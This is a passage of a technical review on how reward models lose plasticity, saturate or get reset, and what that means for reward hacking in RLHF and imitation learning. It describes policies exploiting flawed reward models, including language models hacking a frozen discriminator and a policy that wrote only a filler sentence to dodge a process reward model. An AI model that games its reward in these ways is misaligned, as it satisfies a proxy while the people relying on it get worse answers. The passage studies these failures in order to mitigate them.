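The closest parallel to the whole chain comes from world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond and generate practice data for an agent. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, trained a simulated hopping robot this way. Updating the world model five or ten times as often as usual made the robot perform much worse. To test whether poor data were to blame, they used the policy from a failed run to collect the starting data for a new one. The new robot learned much faster, and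 its world model made smaller errors. The failed policy's data had been good enough, but the original world model had overfitted its early data and couldn't learn well from the data that came later.

Periodically resetting part of the world model improved results in three of four robot tasks, while resetting the agent made the hopping robot worse. So the world model, which the policy trained against, was the network that needed resetting. This makes it plausible that lost plasticity can make a reward model easier to exploit, but it doesn't test that, because a world model learns to predict what happens next, not what people prefer.

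### Four ways to train a reward model

Whether the chain can run depends on where each update starts.

| Training regime | Starting weights for each update | Can lost plasticity keep a flaw open? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen during policy training | None, because there are no updates | No |
| Retrained from the original start each round | The same initial weights every time | Not from one round to the next |
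| Warm-started each round | The previous round's final weights | Yes |
| Updated continuously | The latest weights | Yes |

A frozen reward model's flaws remain exploitable because nobody updates the model to correct them. More plasticity wouldn't help, even if the model's scores are too flat to guide a policy.

Retraining a reward model in rounds addresses a gap in its original data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the first reward model learns from outputs of the initial policy, most of which deserve low rewards, so it can become miscalibrated for high-reward outputs. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, overoptimization shrank over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Lost plasticity could produce such a plateau if each round continued training from the old weights, but not if each round restarted from the original weights,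 since restarting would discard any damage.

Warm-starting a reward model from its earlier weights saves computation but carries over lost plasticity. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes poor generalization after a warm start from failure to fit new data. Either could leave a reward model exploitable. Poor generalization is enough on its own, because a policy needs to find only one close variant of a corrected output that still scores too highly.

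Adversarial imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, and continuously updating the reward model is standard. As *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes, a network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's behavior from the policy's. Its estimated probability D that a behavior came from the expert is converted into a reward, for example −ln(1 − D). Training repeatedly collects behavior from the policy, updates the discriminator, and then updates the policy to make its behavior harder to distinguish from the expert's.

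*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used a discriminator with two layers of 100 tanh units, which can saturate. The discriminator trained on a buffer of the policy's past behavior and recalculated rewards with its latest weights whenever the policy used them. It overfitted easily, so the paper added a penalty on its gradients.

The discriminator's training data can be labeled automatically, because each behavior is known to come from either the expert or the policy. But the correct score for a behavior changes as the policy changes. If the expert does something 20% of the time and the policy does it 5% of the time, an ideal discriminator gives D = 20/(20 + 5) = 0.8 and a reward of 1.61. Once the policy also does it 20% of the time, the discriminator has to lower D to 0.5 and the reward to 0.69 for the same behavior. A reward model trained on fairly stable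 human preferences doesn't have this problem, so discriminators may lose plasticity sooner.

Recent systems use the same loop with generative models. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained language models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using a discriminator as the reward model. When they froze the discriminator, the policy began hacking it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating it, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy's accuracy on math problems collapsed around step 120 with a static reward model but kept improving with an updated one. These updated reward models evidently kept enough plasticity to correct important errors throughout the experiments.

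Some systems train only part of the reward model. In *CoRe* (2026), a video generator trains against a reward model that updates 5 to 10 times per generator step, but only the reward model's final layers receive gradients. Such a reward model can respond quickly to errors that its existing features distinguish, but however plastic its final layers are, it can't learn new features in the earlier layers to distinguish other errors.

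### An example with answer length

Suppose an answer's true value depends only on its length l, which runs from 0 to 10:

v(l) = 0.5·l − max(0, l − 4)

Each unit of length adds 0.5 up to l = 4 and subtracts 0.5 after that. The best length is 4, with a value of 2, while an answer of length 10 has a value of −1. Give the reward model a slope a and one ReLU unit:

r(l) = a·l + u·max(0, w·l + b)

This matches the true value if a = 0.5, u = −1, w = 1 and b = −4. But suppose the first labels covered only short answers, so the reward model learned a = 0.5 and has u = 0. It then gives an answer of length 10 a score of 5. A policy that only maximizes the score will produce answers of that length, and their true value is −1.

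People now compare answers of length 4 and 10, and prefer the shorter one. The reward model had length 10 ahead by 3 points, so the cross-entropy loss on this pair is log(1 + e³), or 3.05. Its derivative with respect to the 3-point lead is 0.95. Write h(l) for the unit's activation and s(l) for the slope of the ReLU at that length. The gradients are then:

| Parameter | Gradient | Live unit (w = 1, b = −4, u = 0) | Dead unit (w = −1, b = −1, any u) |
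| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.95 · (10 − 4) | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| u | 0.95 · (h(10) − h(4)) | 5.7 | 0 |
| w | 0.95 · u · (10·s(10) − 4·s(4)) | 0 until u changes | 0 |
| b | 0.95 · u · (s(10) − s(4)) | 0 until u changes | 0 |

When the unit is live, gradient descent pushes u below zero, which bends the score downward for long answers. With enough comparisons across the range of lengths, the reward model can learn the true curve, and training the policy against it can then lead to l = 4.

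The dead unit's weighted sum is −l − 1, which is negative at every length. Its activation and slope are therefore always 0, so no comparison can change u, w or b, and the score is a·l. Ranking length 4 above length 10 requires a < 0, but ranking length 4 above length 0 requires a > 0, so no value of a satisfies both preferences.

The sign of the slope depends on the mix of labels. At a = 0, each comparison of length 4 with length 10 adds 3 to the gradient of the loss, and each comparison of length 4 with length 0 subtracts 2. The slope therefore ends up slightly negative if there are equal numbers of each, but slightly positive if there are twice as many comparisons with length 0 as with length 10.

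| Reward model | Score at 0 | Score at 4 | Score at 10 | Policy goes to | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new labels | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | −1 |
| Live unit, after learning the curve | 0 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Dead unit, equal numbers (a = −0.078) | 0 | −0.31 | −0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead unit, twice as many with length 0 (a = 0.059) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 10 | −1 |

In the last row, training has cut the score at length 10 from 5 to 0.59, yet the policy still moves to that length. A KL penalty would hold the policy back more than before, because the score now rises so slowly. The failure would also show up in the average training loss, which is 0.67 or 0.68 with the dead unit, barely better than the 0.693 from giving every answer the same score. The true curve has a loss of about 0.1.

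The example also shows why the size of the gradient can mislead. In the simplest setting that Gauthier and colleagues analyze, the reward model learns true values directly, and one training step on an output changes its score by about

−η · (r − v) · ‖∇r‖²

where η is the learning rate and ‖∇r‖² is the squared size of the score's gradient with respect to the weights. At length 10 this is 10² + 6² = 136 with the live unit and 10² = 100 with the dead one. The damaged reward model still responds strongly to the correction, but it can only tilt the whole line. What it has lost is the ability to lower the scores of long answers without also changing how it ranks short ones.

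A real reward model has many thousands of units, and an active unit can often replace a dead one. In that case, lost plasticity would slow the correction rather than prevent it, and developers could fix the flaw by training longer.

### How lost plasticity could protect a reward model

The dead unit does harm because the bend in the curve is real. Suppose instead that longer answers are always better, with a true value of 0.5·l, and careless labelers wrongly prefer length 4 to length 10. A live unit can learn a false bend and send the policy to length 4, for a true value of 2. With the dead unit, and twice as many correct comparisons of 4 with 0 as wrong comparisons of 4 with 10, the policy stays at length 10, for a true value of 5. If the two kinds of comparison are equal in number, the policy goes to length 0, for a true value of 0. Dead units limit what a reward model can learn, which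 helps only if they block more errors than useful detail.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, propose this kind of protection after finding that dormant units seemed to limit overoptimization in an image generator. But those units were in the critic, and the reward model was fixed.

A reward model that changes slowly may also preserve accurate early reward estimates. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a reward model trained on early data and then frozen did as well as the ideal baseline in five of seven tasks. Performance collapsed in tasks where the frozen model contained errors. Updating the reward model was also risky, because it and the critic could already favor the hack by the time the policy changed its behavior. Resistance to change is useful only when the early estimates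 are right and the later data are misleading.

A highly plastic reward model can overfit the latest labels. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searched for answers that a reward model scored wrongly and used them as corrections. The original reward model was 68.75% accurate on a set of safety comparisons. Training a new one from scratch on the original data and the corrections gave 67.01%. Fine-tuning the original on the corrections alone reduced its accuracy to 51.51%, close to chance, and a penalty on changes to its last hidden layer raised this only to 52.32%. Fine-tuning changed the model too much, whereas a model too rigid to learn would have stayed near 68.75%.

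Similar forgetting occurs in control tasks. *FLoRA* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a robot's reward model on new preferences can make it forget the reward it learned earlier. *EvIL* (2024) describes the same risk for discriminators, which can lose the useful signals they gave earlier policies, and recommends keeping all past policy behavior in the training data. Gauthier and colleagues' results support keeping the full history rather than part of it. Increasing the number of stored points from 1 to 500 didn't reliably prevent the policy from collapsing.

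Updating a discriminator quickly causes problems even when it forgets nothing. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) points out that the rewards become erratic as the discriminator changes. If it learns to separate the policy from the expert perfectly, the reward becomes almost constant and gives the policy no guidance. The music system in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) therefore updates its discriminator only while the policy's average reward from it is above 1.0, and otherwise freezes it so that the policy can catch up. For a single output, a reward of 1.0 corresponds to D = 0.63.

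### Rival predictions

These accounts differ in what should happen when developers reset a reward model and retrain it on all the labels collected so far.

| Account | Effect of the reset | More dormant units in the reward model | When exploitability should be highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost plasticity blocks corrections | Known flaws close | More exploitation, if the units matter for the correction | After long training from the same weights |
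| Dead units block spurious detail | The new units fit more noise, so exploitation rises | Less exploitation | When labels are noisy and most units are active |
| Slow change preserves sound judgments | Exploitation rises if later labels are misleading | Less exploitation, if dormancy slows harmful changes | After fast updates on misleading labels |
| High plasticity overfits the latest labels | Helps, but adding the old labels without a reset helps too | No consistent effect | After training on a narrow new batch |
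| The policy outruns the labels | Little lasting effect | No consistent effect | When the policy moves far between labeling rounds |

A successful reset doesn't confirm that a network had lost plasticity, because resets can also help by erasing harmful effects of early training. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced periodic resets because agents overfitted their early experience and ignored useful evidence that came later. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends resets for agents whose early data are noisy. It also reports that plasticity loss is greatest very early in training. If reward models behave similarly, the first few warm-started rounds could matter more than the total number of rounds.

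Klein and colleagues add that a reset can help an agent explore by changing which actions it overrates. Resetting a reward model also changes its errors, so the policy's old exploits may stop working before the policy has found new ones. This could make the reward model look harder to exploit than it is. To test whether the reset helped, researchers would have to train a policy against the reset reward model, to the same KL divergence as before, and then compare gold rewards.

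Varying the starting weights and the data separately would distinguish several of the accounts. Developers could train the reward model from its current weights and from its initial weights, with one run from each starting point on only the latest labels and another on all the labels. If adding the old labels fixes the model trained from its current weights, the problem was forgetting. If training on all the labels for the same number of steps fixes the flaw only from the initial weights, lost plasticity is the likelier explanation, though overfitting to early labels could produce the same result. A loss on the new labels that stays high would point to lost trainability. If the flaw remains from both starting points with all the labels, the cause is probably the labels or the network's capacity.

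## Saturation in a reward model that is no longer trained

Many developers freeze the reward model before they train the policy, so it can't lose plasticity during that training. But its earlier training may have left units that barely respond to their inputs, regions where the score is almost flat, or features too narrow to separate good outputs from bad ones. Researchers use "saturation" to describe the training loss, hidden units and the output score, and saturation of each affects exploitation differently.

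### The loss, the units and the score

The training loss saturates once the reward model ranks its training pairs correctly by a wide margin. If d is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to d has size 1/(1 + e^d). This is 0.5 when d is 0, 0.047 when d is 3 and about 0.0025 when d is 6, so a tied pair has about 200 times as much influence as one with a six-point difference. The network hasn't necessarily lost plasticity, since a new pair that it ranks wrongly by 3 points still produces a gradient of 0.95. The harm comes from what the reward model didn't learn because its loss was already so small.

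*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with a network of 500 hidden units that had to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift opened a small gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. That coordinate alone made the loss negligible, so almost no gradient remained for learning to use the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay and dropout didn't help.

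Preference data can have the same structure. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. If the additions are independent, then in pairs where only one response has the phrase, it is the preferred one 16 times out of 17. A reward model that adds 2.8 points (ln 16) for the phrase fits those pairs as well as the phrase alone allows. The gradient is then 0.06 on each of the 16 pairs and 0.94 on the exception, so the total gradient available for learning about quality across these 17 pairs has fallen by almost four fifths. The phrase does not reduce the gradient on the 32% of pairs in which both responses or neither have it.

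A pair can also have little influence on training while the reward model still ranks it wrongly. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of the output head's gradient is 1/(1 + e^d) times the distance between the network's representations of the two responses, where d is the preferred response's lead in reward. If the reward model misranks a pair by 3 points but the representations are only 0.1 apart, the gradient has size 0.095. A correctly ranked pair with a one-point lead and a distance of 2 has a gradient of 0.54, more than five times as large. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the closest representations and the smallest gradients, since a good solution and a bad one may differ by a single error. Dividing each pair's loss by its distance improved results on this category by more than 5%, so standard training leaves reward models less sensitive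 to small, decisive errors than they could be.

Once a reward model's weights are fixed, the gradients of its saturated hidden units no longer matter, but the units' outputs still barely change when the response does. If a unit that once detected invented facts now outputs nearly 1 for every response, it can't lower the score of a response that invents facts.

The output score saturates when a function such as tanh compresses it. Reward models for control tasks often end in a tanh, which keeps scores between −1 and 1. The tanh turns inputs of 3 and 6 into scores of 0.995 and 0.99999, which preserves their order but shrinks the difference from 3 to 0.005. Bounding the score also keeps the loss from saturating. Two scores can differ by at most 2, so the gradient of the loss with respect to that difference never falls below about 0.12, and training keeps pushing correctly ranked responses toward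 the flat ends of the tanh.

### Features that the score ignores

If a reward model ignores a feature that matters, the policy can change that feature without losing reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this does harm, using a model in which people value several attributes that compete for limited resources but the proxy reward counts only some of them. If optimization converges, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its minimum, because if one were still above it, the system could score higher by moving resources from that attribute to one the proxy counts.

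Their example is a content recommender that affects ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes. None can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only the first two. Suppose the attributes start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a true value of 18. As optimization raises the proxy, the true value can rise to 20, when all four attributes are 5. But the proxy is highest when the first two are about 7.1 and the others are 0, which gives a true value of about 14.1. The true value rises and then falls, as in the overoptimization experiments, even though the proxy measures both of its attributes perfectly.

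The result depends on whether attributes compete. If keeping an attribute that the reward model ignores doesn't reduce the reward from other attributes, training doesn't push it in either direction, and a KL penalty keeps it near its starting level. Attributes of a language model's answers are likely to compete. Vague statements are easier to produce than correct specific ones, so a reward model that ignores specificity favors vagueness.

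*Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports an extreme case with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The model, from the Qwen family, penalized wrong steps but didn't measure progress. A policy trained against it on math problems ended up writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no wrong steps to penalize. By contrast, with a second process reward model, from Skywork, 43% of the policy's reward gains came from style. The Qwen model's insensitivity probably came from its training objective, and the experiment doesn't implicate saturated units. It does show that a policy can stop attempting the problems altogether when the score doesn't measure progress.

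### Discarding features on purpose

Ignoring a feature helps if the feature is unrelated to quality. *Gradient Starvation* acknowledges that starvation can prevent overfitting when the dominant feature stays reliable on new data. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built InfoRM, a reward model designed to narrow its features. A language model reads a response and produces the means and standard deviations of a set of normal distributions. InfoRM draws a number from each distribution, and a small network turns the numbers into a score.

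Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss plus β times the KL divergence of those distributions from a standard normal. A number with mean m and standard deviation s adds ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²) nats to the divergence. If m = 0 and s = 1 for every response, the number carries no information and adds nothing. At m = 2 and s = 0.1 it adds 3.8 nats, so it survives training only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to offset the penalty.

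Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then trained policies with PPO on equal numbers of both kinds of prompt. PPO used no KL penalty with either InfoRM or the plain standard model. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers, seeing each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won and lost; the rest were ties.

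| Language model | Helpfulness, against standard | Harmlessness, against standard | Helpfulness, against standard with KL penalty | Harmlessness, against standard with KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 58.5 – 13.9 | 63.6 – 7.6 | 64.4 – 9.9 | 34.9 – 28.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.5 – 8.6 | 68.6 – 9.5 | 70.5 – 9.1 | 37.6 – 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.1 – 13.4 | 69.7 – 5.9 | 62.1 – 14.7 | 29.7 – 37.8 |
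| Llama 3 8B | 40.5 – 20.1 | 69.2 – 6.5 | 63.1 – 12.1 | 25.1 – 27.3 |

InfoRM's advantage on harmlessness mostly disappeared when the standard reward model was used with a KL penalty, and two of the four InfoRM policies lost slightly more often than they won. Quality on harmlessness prompts also declined late in training under InfoRM, so some exploitation remained. On helpfulness, InfoRM won clearly in every case. Its policies also wrote shorter answers, which fits with InfoRM having discarded some of the reward for length.

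The reward models' accuracy differed much less than the policies did. InfoRM was about as accurate as the standard model on comparisons like those in the training data, and 1.2 to 3.8 points more accurate on RewardBench. Narrower features evidently did more to prevent exploitation than to improve accuracy.

InfoRM's narrower features could still reveal exploitation. Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the starting policy's answers in InfoRM's representation. Distance wasn't a reliable sign of hacking in the standard model's representation. Adding a penalty on the distance in InfoRM's representation further improved its policies, especially on harmlessness.

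InfoRM's KL term penalizes irrelevant features and features that matter but rarely decide a training pair in the same way. If annotators usually prefer longer answers, length may improve predictions enough to offset the penalty, while a feature that detects a rare but serious error may not. InfoRM narrows features according to how well they predict preferences, but accidental saturation doesn't select them this way. InfoRM's success is therefore weak evidence that saturated units would make a reward model harder to exploit.

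### Why a flat score isn't a safe one

Razin and colleagues proved that a policy improves slowly when the reward model gives its outputs nearly the same score. To test this, they used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward and trained five reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the preference pairs came from the starting policy. They made a sixth by pulling the gold reward's scores closer together without changing their ranking. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against each reward model, and another against the gold reward directly.

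| Reward used for training | Variance on the starting policy's outputs | Accuracy on those outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only on the starting policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Gold reward, flattened | 0.111 | 100% |

The flattened reward ranked every pair correctly, but the gold reward rose much more slowly under it than under less accurate models. Across all these rewards, the rise in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting policy's outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to the flattened model, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself.

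Slow optimization only delays exploitation. Dividing every score by ten cuts the variance by a factor of 100, so the minimum time for a given improvement, according to Razin and colleagues' theorem, grows by a factor of 100^(1/3), or about 4.6. The same outputs still have the highest scores, so a policy that trains for longer can still find them. Best-of-n sampling would choose the same responses. With a KL penalty, dividing the scores by ten has the same effect as making λ ten times larger. The policy then stays closer to its starting point, but it gives up genuine improvements as well as exploits.

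Flatness also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can give nearly equal rewards to one policy's outputs and widely different rewards to another's. A frozen reward model that is flat around the starting policy may therefore be both steep and wrong elsewhere.

Some training methods remove even the delay. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It draws several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) proves that multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the result of this kind of normalization. If the rewards for four answers differ only in the third decimal place because the score has saturated, GRPO scales those differences up to the usual size,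 including any that are errors.

Learning stops only if all the rewards in a group of answers are exactly equal. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) addresses this for tasks with right-or-wrong rewards. When a policy solves a problem 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain only correct answers and so provide no training signal.

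### Flattening high scores on purpose

Flattening can reduce exploitation if it happens where the reward model is least reliable. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) leave the reward model unchanged and transform its score using Preference as Reward (PAR). The policy's reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that its answer beats one from the starting policy, averaged over up to ten such reference answers. This probability is a sigmoid of the difference between the two answers' scores. Early in training the scores are similar, so the reward is near 0.5, where the sigmoid has its maximum slope of 0.25. When the policy's answer scores 3 points higher than the reference, the slope is only 0.045.

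Under PAR, the policy therefore gains far more by improving its worse answers than by pushing a high score to an extreme. Raising one answer's lead from 3 points to 10 adds 7 to the raw score but only 0.05 to the PAR reward, while raising another's from −1 to 1 adds 2 to the raw score and 0.46 to the PAR reward.

For the main comparison, Fu and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, about 33,000 examples and one epoch of PPO. DeepSeek-V3 judged the resulting policies against the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below include a correction for answer length.

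| Reward given to the policy | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score standardized by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid, centered on a high reference score | 47.6% |
| Raw score from the averaged weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
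| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because the running mean and its ceiling rose along with the policy's scores. When training continued for a second epoch, the win rates of the running-range and averaged-weights methods fell, while PAR's stayed high.

The position of the flat region mattered too. Applying the sigmoid to the raw score without subtracting a reference worked much worse than PAR, even when PAR used only one reference answer. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right, with a slope that rises from about 0.0004 at the start to 0.75 at a lead of 3. The policy learned slowly at first and then hacked the reward, although this function also levels off at high scores.

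The reward model's predicted chance of winning tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, then became less reliable. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points, where PAR's slope is still 0.16, so PAR continues to reward some movement into the unreliable region. PAR also preserves the reward model's ranking when there is one reference answer. In the earlier answer-length example, the reward model trained only on short answers scored lengths 4, 7 and 10 at 2, 3.5 and 5. With length 4 as the reference, PAR turns these scores into 0.5, 0.82 and 0.95. The worst answer, length 10, still scores highest, but going from length 7 to 10 now adds less than half as much reward as going from 4 to 7, so a KL penalty can stop the policy sooner.

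PAR limits the total reward, and therefore the gain from every feature, including those the reward model scores wrongly. A saturated hidden unit fixes the contribution of only one feature, so the others can still raise the score. If that feature penalized a particular fault, the policy can keep collecting reward for length or style while the fault gets worse.

Some of PAR's benefit comes from stabilizing the critic, which is separate from preventing exploitation. In further PPO runs on Anthropic's helpfulness data, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model first hacked the raw score, and then the proxy reward collapsed along with the win rate. PAR prevented both the hacking and the collapse, which was a failure of optimization. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, and they prove that bounded rewards limit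 the variance of the policy's returns to 1/(1 − γ)². With their discount factor, γ = 0.999, that limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. The unstable critic losses they measured are better evidence for their argument. The logarithm of a sigmoid, which levels off at high scores much as PAR does, may have done worse because it has no lower limit, so very bad answers still get large negative rewards.

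PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. For Llama 3.1, the win rate under the raw score fell from about 0.68 to 0.52, while PAR ended near 0.62 after a similar decline. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed no lasting reward hacking and did slightly better with the raw score (0.84) than with PAR (0.81). Fu and colleagues take the smaller effect as support for the critic explanation. GRPO's normalization could also contribute, because it largely undoes PAR's compression among answers with similarly high scores.

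Ranking an exploit below a good answer requires changing the reward model itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this before freezing the reward model. The method repeatedly samples answers, selects those the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the reward model to lower their scores relative to a reference policy's answers while still fitting the human comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, rejection sampling (best-of-n) beat human-written summaries 32.0% of the time with the original reward model and 39.2% with the fine-tuned one. PPO without a KL penalty also produced a good policy, even though the policy had moved far from its starting point. The method requires no new labels, but the reward model must still be able to learn.

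## What resetting networks restores, in agents and in reward networks

Replacing some of a network's weights with new random values can restore its ability to learn, but it also erases some of what the network has already learned. Most experiments with such resets use agents and measure how well the agent performs afterwards. These experiments show that resets often help agents, but whether they would also help a reward model depends on why they work.

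### Resetting layers and keeping the data

Nikishin and colleagues (2022) gave the name "primacy bias" to agents' harmful overfitting to early experience. They demonstrated it with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores experience in a replay buffer and trains a policy and critics on samples from it. An agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, and then trained normally. It still hadn't recovered after almost a million more steps.

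An agent that behaves badly also collects poor data, so the researchers tested whether poor data explained failures like this. They took the buffer of an agent that had failed after making nine updates per step and gave it to a newly initialized agent, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The old agent's data had been good enough, but its networks couldn't learn from them.

The remedy has three steps:

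1. Train the agent normally for a fixed number of steps.
2. Replace the weights in the last few layers, or in the whole network, with random values.
3. Keep the replay buffer and continue training on it.

How much of the network to reset depended on the task. In Atari games, resetting only the last of five layers worked best, and resetting the whole network noticeably hurt performance, perhaps because visual features take a long time to relearn. SAC, which receives direct measurements of the robot's state, could be reset completely every 200,000 steps. With resets, the Atari agent's score rose from 0.380 to 0.478 across 26 games, and SAC's rose from 501 to 656 across ten robot tasks. An agent that controls robots from camera images improved from 569 to 762.

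The benefit depended heavily on how many updates the agent made per step of experience. For SAC, the scores were:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, resets may have hurt performance, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Emptying the buffer at each reset hurt performance badly, which is another reason to keep all the old labels when resetting a reward model.

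### Replacing individual units

Resetting a layer discards its useful units along with the useless ones. Sokar and colleagues (2023) developed a more selective method, ReDo, based on their dormancy score. At regular intervals, ReDo finds the dormant units, gives each one new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero. A reset unit at first contributes nothing to the next layer, but it can learn if it is active on some inputs.

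In the earlier answer-length example, the dead unit had w = −1 and b = −1, so no comparison could change it. If ReDo happened to draw w = 1 and b = −4 for this unit, it would become the live unit from that example, with u = 0. The reset itself would not change any answer's score, but the next comparison between lengths 4 and 10 could start to bend the curve.

Sokar and colleagues tested ReDo with DQN on 17 Atari games, with five runs per game. DQN's performance collapsed as the number of updates per step increased, but adding ReDo let it benefit from the extra updates. At one update per step, ReDo beat periodic layer resets and weight decay, which performed about equally well. Making the network up to four times wider helped only slightly and left a similar share of units dormant. Deleting the dormant units without replacing them didn't affect performance, so ReDo's benefit must come from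 the new units.

Continual backpropagation, from Dohare and colleagues (2024), replaces a tiny fraction of units at every training step. It chooses them by utility, a running average of the size of a unit's activation times the total size of its outgoing weights. If a unit's average activation is 0.5 and its outgoing weights add up to 4 in absolute value, its utility is 2. On the long sequence of ImageNet tasks, continual backpropagation did better than every other method they tried. When a network learned 100 image classes in stages, the method eliminated the 5% accuracy gap between that network and one trained from scratch. For the walking robot, they had to add a slight L2 penalty because without it the results depended too much on the settings.

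Activation is a poor guide to usefulness when units use tanh, as they often do in reward models for control tasks. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) therefore scores units by 1 − h², the slope of the tanh, instead of |h|, the size of the activation. A unit stuck at an output of 0.995 scores 0.995 under the original rule, close to the maximum, but only 0.01 under the new one. However, the new rule may also replace a useful saturated unit, such as one that outputs nearly 1 for good answers and nearly −1 for bad ones.

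### Adding a new head without changing predictions

To separate restored plasticity from the changes in exploration that an ordinary reset causes, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, added new weights without changing any predictions. Their method works on the head, the last two of the network's five layers:

1. Freeze the current head, h.
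2. Create a head with random weights and make two identical copies of it, g₁ and g₂.
3. Freeze g₂, train g₁, and use h(x) + g₁(x) − g₂(x) as the prediction from then on.

At first g₁ and g₂ cancel out, so every prediction stays the same. The number of trainable weights also stays the same, because g₁ replaces the old head, h, as the part that learns. If an agent that had stopped improving starts improving again, the most likely reason is that h had lost plasticity.

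The injection experiments covered 57 Atari games, using a variant of DQN and three random seeds. In Phoenix, the agent's score had stalled, and injection doubled its final score. In Assault, the score had also stalled, but injection made no difference. To get further, the agent had to start using an action that had been irrelevant until then, so its problem was exploration. In Robotank, the agent was still improving without help, and injection added nothing. Over all the games, agents given injection scored 20% higher than those given the other remedies tested. One of these was an ordinary reset, which made no significant difference. By default, DQN makes only one update every four steps, which may be too few for ordinary resets to help.

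Injection could also help test whether lost plasticity keeps a reward model exploitable. It would not change the model's scores at first, so the policy's exploits would still work. Developers could then retrain one copy of the reward model with its old head and another with the new head, using the same labels. If only the copy with the new head learned to score the exploits correctly, lost plasticity would probably be the cause of the old head's failure.

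### Drops in performance after a reset

After an ordinary reset, an agent acts on partly or wholly untrained weights until it has relearned from its buffer. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) avoids this by keeping two networks, one of which acts while the other trains on the same stored experience. At fixed intervals, the trained network takes over, and the one it replaces is reset and trains in the background before it acts again.

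They compared AltNet with three alternatives on four simulated-robot environments, with ten seeds each. The scores below are normalized areas under the learning curve, so they reflect performance throughout training, not just at the end.

| Method | 1 update per step | 4 updates per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAC without resets | 430 | 409 |
| Periodic full resets | 467 | 565 |
| Ensemble whose members reset in turn | 510 | 585 |
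| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

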